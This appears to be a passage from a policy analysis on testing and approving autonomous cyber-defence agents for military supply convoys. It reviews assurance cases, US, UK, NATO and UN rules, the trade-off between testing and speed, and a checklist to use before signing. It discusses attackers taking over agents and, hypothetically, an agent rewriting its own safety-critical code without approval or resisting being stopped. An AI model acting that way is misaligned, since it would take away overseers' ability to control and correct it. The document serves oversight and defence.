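It could also give the agent narrower authority, for example by removing its power to change or restart steering and braking software even when the vehicle is parked. The steering claim would no longer depend on speed. But suppose the agent used this power to defeat six of the 61 test attacks. Without that power, it would have failed eight times instead of twice, and the results would support a success rate of only about 78% with 95% confidence. The authority would have to accept that figure in writing or choose a route on which a maintenance team could reach the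 vehicles.

Refusing deployment is right when neither remedy works. If the independent team had taken over agents in 20 of its 400 attacks, narrowing an agent's authority in its own settings would be useless, because an attacker who took over the agent could change the settings back. The agents should then not be deployed unless a separate component that the attacker cannot alter enforces the narrower limits.

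### Whether assurance cases improve decisions

The strongest evidence that an assurance case can fail is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case, an assurance case about safety, had missed the danger. Its writers had left many hazards open or unclassified. Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

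Nancy Leveson, an MIT specialist in system safety, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to explain away contrary evidence. She wanted engineers to look for ways the system could be unsafe. The British defence standard on safety illustrates the problem. It asks for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case, but a supplier can make a case more compelling without making the system safer.

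Supporters reply that a written argument at least lets critics see its weak steps. In the convoy's case, the reviewer found the fault because the table listed the assumption about the sensor. But there is little evidence for this benefit. *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2017) draws on a survey of more than 50 sources and interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners. Such a study can show why practitioners value assurance cases, but not whether projects that use them have fewer accidents.

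An assurance case may only make a weak decision look careful if nobody tries to refute it. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein proposed a partial remedy called eliminative argumentation, in which confidence grows only as people rule out specific reasons for doubt. The authority could apply it by paying a second team to write the case against deployment. That team should not work for the supplier, and the authority should judge it by the faults it finds. With this scrutiny, an assurance case is probably worth its cost.

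### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The best-known official rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so it covers neither the supply vehicles nor their cyber-defence agents.

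Michael Horowitz, then the head of the Pentagon office responsible for the directive, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add them to it. This reasoning is less convincing for an agent that can stop a vehicle than for one that protects office computers. If the vehicle is armed, its weapon system would come under the directive, so testers would presumably have to examine what the agent could do to that system.

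The directive's test rules are still a useful model for agents it does not cover. It requires realistic tests of weapon systems against adaptive adversaries, including an analysis of unexpected emergent behaviour. After the initial operational tests, testers must check that any change to the system has not made critical safety features worse. If the system gains a new operating state, they must examine its behaviour in that state. A change in how it moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system.

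No rule specifically covers systems that learn in use. If a learned change counts as a change to the system, an agent that adjusts its behaviour every hour would need new tests every hour. A programme could hardly comply unless it kept learning within tested limits or postponed it until after the mission.

Many autonomous weapons also need two senior reviews, one before formal development and another before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff conduct both, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Before fielding, the reviewers must confirm that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially, so a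 new enemy method could require one even if the software stayed the same.

The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, some supervised defences against incoming attacks, and non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. Legislative text in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* would require the secretary to give notice of such waivers.

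Outsiders can't easily judge how well the review works. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through it. When asked in 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons.

### The June 2026 memorandum and the missing update

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on 5 June 2026. It gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required a review every year after that. No new version had appeared by the end of September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language summary of a Washington Post report. Anyone relying on the 2023 text should check for a newer version.

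The memorandum covers AI throughout the national security agencies, so unlike the directive, it applies to a cyber-defence agent. AI that these agencies adopt must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Reliability means performing as required under given conditions, while robustness includes maintaining a level of performance outside the intended conditions. Testing an agent only within its operating conditions may therefore provide good evidence of reliability but none of robustness.

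Controllability means being able to monitor and correct a system. Headquarters can do neither while a vehicle is out of contact, so the convoy would have to rely on its runtime monitors, and the memorandum does not settle whether that is enough. The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier that could silently update the convoy's agents would break that rule, even if the update were an improvement.

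Standard methods for testing and verifying AI were due for internal review within 120 days, by 3 October. The memorandum itself contains no test thresholds and no rule for agents that learn during a mission.

The Pentagon's software instruction of September 2026 fills part of the gap by requiring people to approve AI-generated changes to critical functions. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* reports that it covers national security systems and connects operational evaluation to the automated process that builds and delivers software. An agent that rewrote its own safety-critical code on day 12 without a person's approval would probably violate the instruction.

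### British, European and international rules

The UK Ministry of Defence published *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, known as JSP 936, in November 2024. Its first part is mandatory within the ministry. It covers AI across defence, not only in weapons, and requires the ministry's main organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for the use of AI. It applies throughout a system's life, which should include changes after deployment.

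In 2021, NATO's members agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI. The reliability principle requires an AI application to have a well-defined use and to undergo testing and assurance throughout its life cycle. The governability principle calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles are political commitments and do not specify what results a system must achieve to pass.

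The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) is a non-binding white paper with recommendations for developers and governments. The EU's AI Act is legally binding, but it excludes AI used exclusively for military purposes.

UN talks on autonomous weapons have settled very little about testing. In 2019 the participating states endorsed 11 guiding principles, one of which calls for risk assessment during design, development, testing and deployment. A newer draft would have required autonomous weapons to operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which also relays Washington Post reporting, says US and Russian diplomats had those words removed in early September 2026, along with a requirement that a person check certain targets selected by AI. The text was only a draft, and states were due to discuss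 a formal mandate in Geneva from 16 to 20 November.

| Document | Binding? | Does it cover the convoy's agents? | Learning in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Within the US department, which can rewrite it | No | New checks after changes, but no specific rule |
| June 2026 memorandum | On US agencies, but it gives nobody a right to sue | Yes, if they are American | General duty of assurance |
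| JSP 936, part 1 | Within the UK ministry | Yes, if they are British | Through its duties across the system's life |
| NATO's principles | Politically | Yes, in general terms | Assurance across the life cycle |
| European Defence Agency's paper | No | As advice | As advice |
| UN draft of September 2026 | No | No, because they are not weapons | Words on predictability and reliability removed |

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already obliges its parties to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. A lawful weapon can still be unreliable, so a legal review cannot replace the technical evidence.

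### The dispute over speed

The January 2026 US strategy for adopting AI created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements unless they are set by statute. According to a critical account in War on the Rocks, the strategy also called for adopting new frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, within 30 days of release. But Hegseth had already cut the staff of the office that oversees operational testing by about half in May 2025, also according to the account, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list.

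These critics agree that removing barriers was overdue, but they argue that the department has not built the capacity to evaluate what it now adopts so quickly. The June memorandum makes assurance one of its four pillars but names no office to lead the work and provides no money for it. The critics also argue that haste can hinder adoption, because operators stop using systems when nobody has worked out how they fail.

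A report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, supports part of this complaint. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the office's survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The division that helps staff follow the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

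A Senate bill would give a new command for autonomous systems its own operational test authority, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. This could shorten the wait for tests, but the testers would answer to a commander whose job is to field such systems quickly.

The counterargument is that delay also leads to deaths, because a unit without a defence against drones or malware remains in danger until one is approved. Announcing the proposed Autonomous Warfare Command, Hegseth said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", as reported in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The military goes further in its revised targeting doctrine, where it anticipates that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems,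 according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

Hegseth's 28 September memo on counter-drone weapons turns this reply into procedure. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders should weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using a system. Approvers must use relevant earlier test results and may grant temporary approval when testing indicates a low or manageable risk. A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk.

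These rules are sensible for a jammer that stays the same from one base to the next. They would work poorly for a learning agent, which may have changed since the earlier review. Temporary approval would suit such an agent better, provided its authority were also narrower.

Whether another month of tests is worth the delay depends largely on how likely a serious flaw is. Suppose that a group of vehicles suffers 10 units of harm a month without agents, 3 with sound agents and 40 with agents that have a serious flaw. Another month of tests would find such a flaw 80% of the time, and the flawed agents would then stay behind. If p is the probability of a flaw, the expected harm over a year is:

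deploy now: 12 × (3(1 − p) + 40p) = 36 + 444p

test first: 10 + 11 × (3(1 − p) + 0.8p × 10 + 0.2p × 40) = 43 + 143p

The extra tests are worthwhile if p is above about 2.3%, assuming nobody notices the flaw in service. If users discover the flaw and withdraw the agents after one month, the threshold rises to about 23%. Early deployment is therefore much easier to defend on a staffed network than on vehicles that may be out of contact for days.

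Some senior officers also want firm evidence before AI applies force. Adm. Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, said people must have confidence that AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Questions before signing

The approval should name the exact version, the vehicles, the conditions, the powers granted, the expiry date and the person who accepted each remaining doubt. Before signing, the reviewer should put the following questions to the people who did the work, not only to the supplier's representative. Any answer in the right-hand column should stop the deployment until someone repairs the fault or removes the power that makes it dangerous.

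| Question | Answer that should stop the deployment |
|---|---|
| Is the version on the vehicles the one that passed the tests? | Nobody has compared their measurements |
| Who set the pass marks, and when? | The supplier, or anyone who had already seen the results |
| Who tried to defeat the agent? | Only its developers, or only scripted attackers |
| Which untested assumption would cause the most harm if it were false? | One that could lead to deaths or strand the convoy |
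| Which of the agent's actions can nobody undo? | The list is incomplete, or one of them can bypass the runtime monitor |
| What can change after departure? | Learning can alter the rules, the duties or the monitor |
| What can one hostile agent make the others do? | Delete software, or stop the whole convoy |
| What happens when contact ends? | The agent keeps all its powers indefinitely |
| Who has stopped the agent in a trial with the unit? | Nobody, or only with the agent's cooperation |
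| Which requirements has someone waived? | One that supplied the only evidence against an irreversible harm |
| What did the team arguing against deployment find? | There was no such team, or nobody has answered its main objection |
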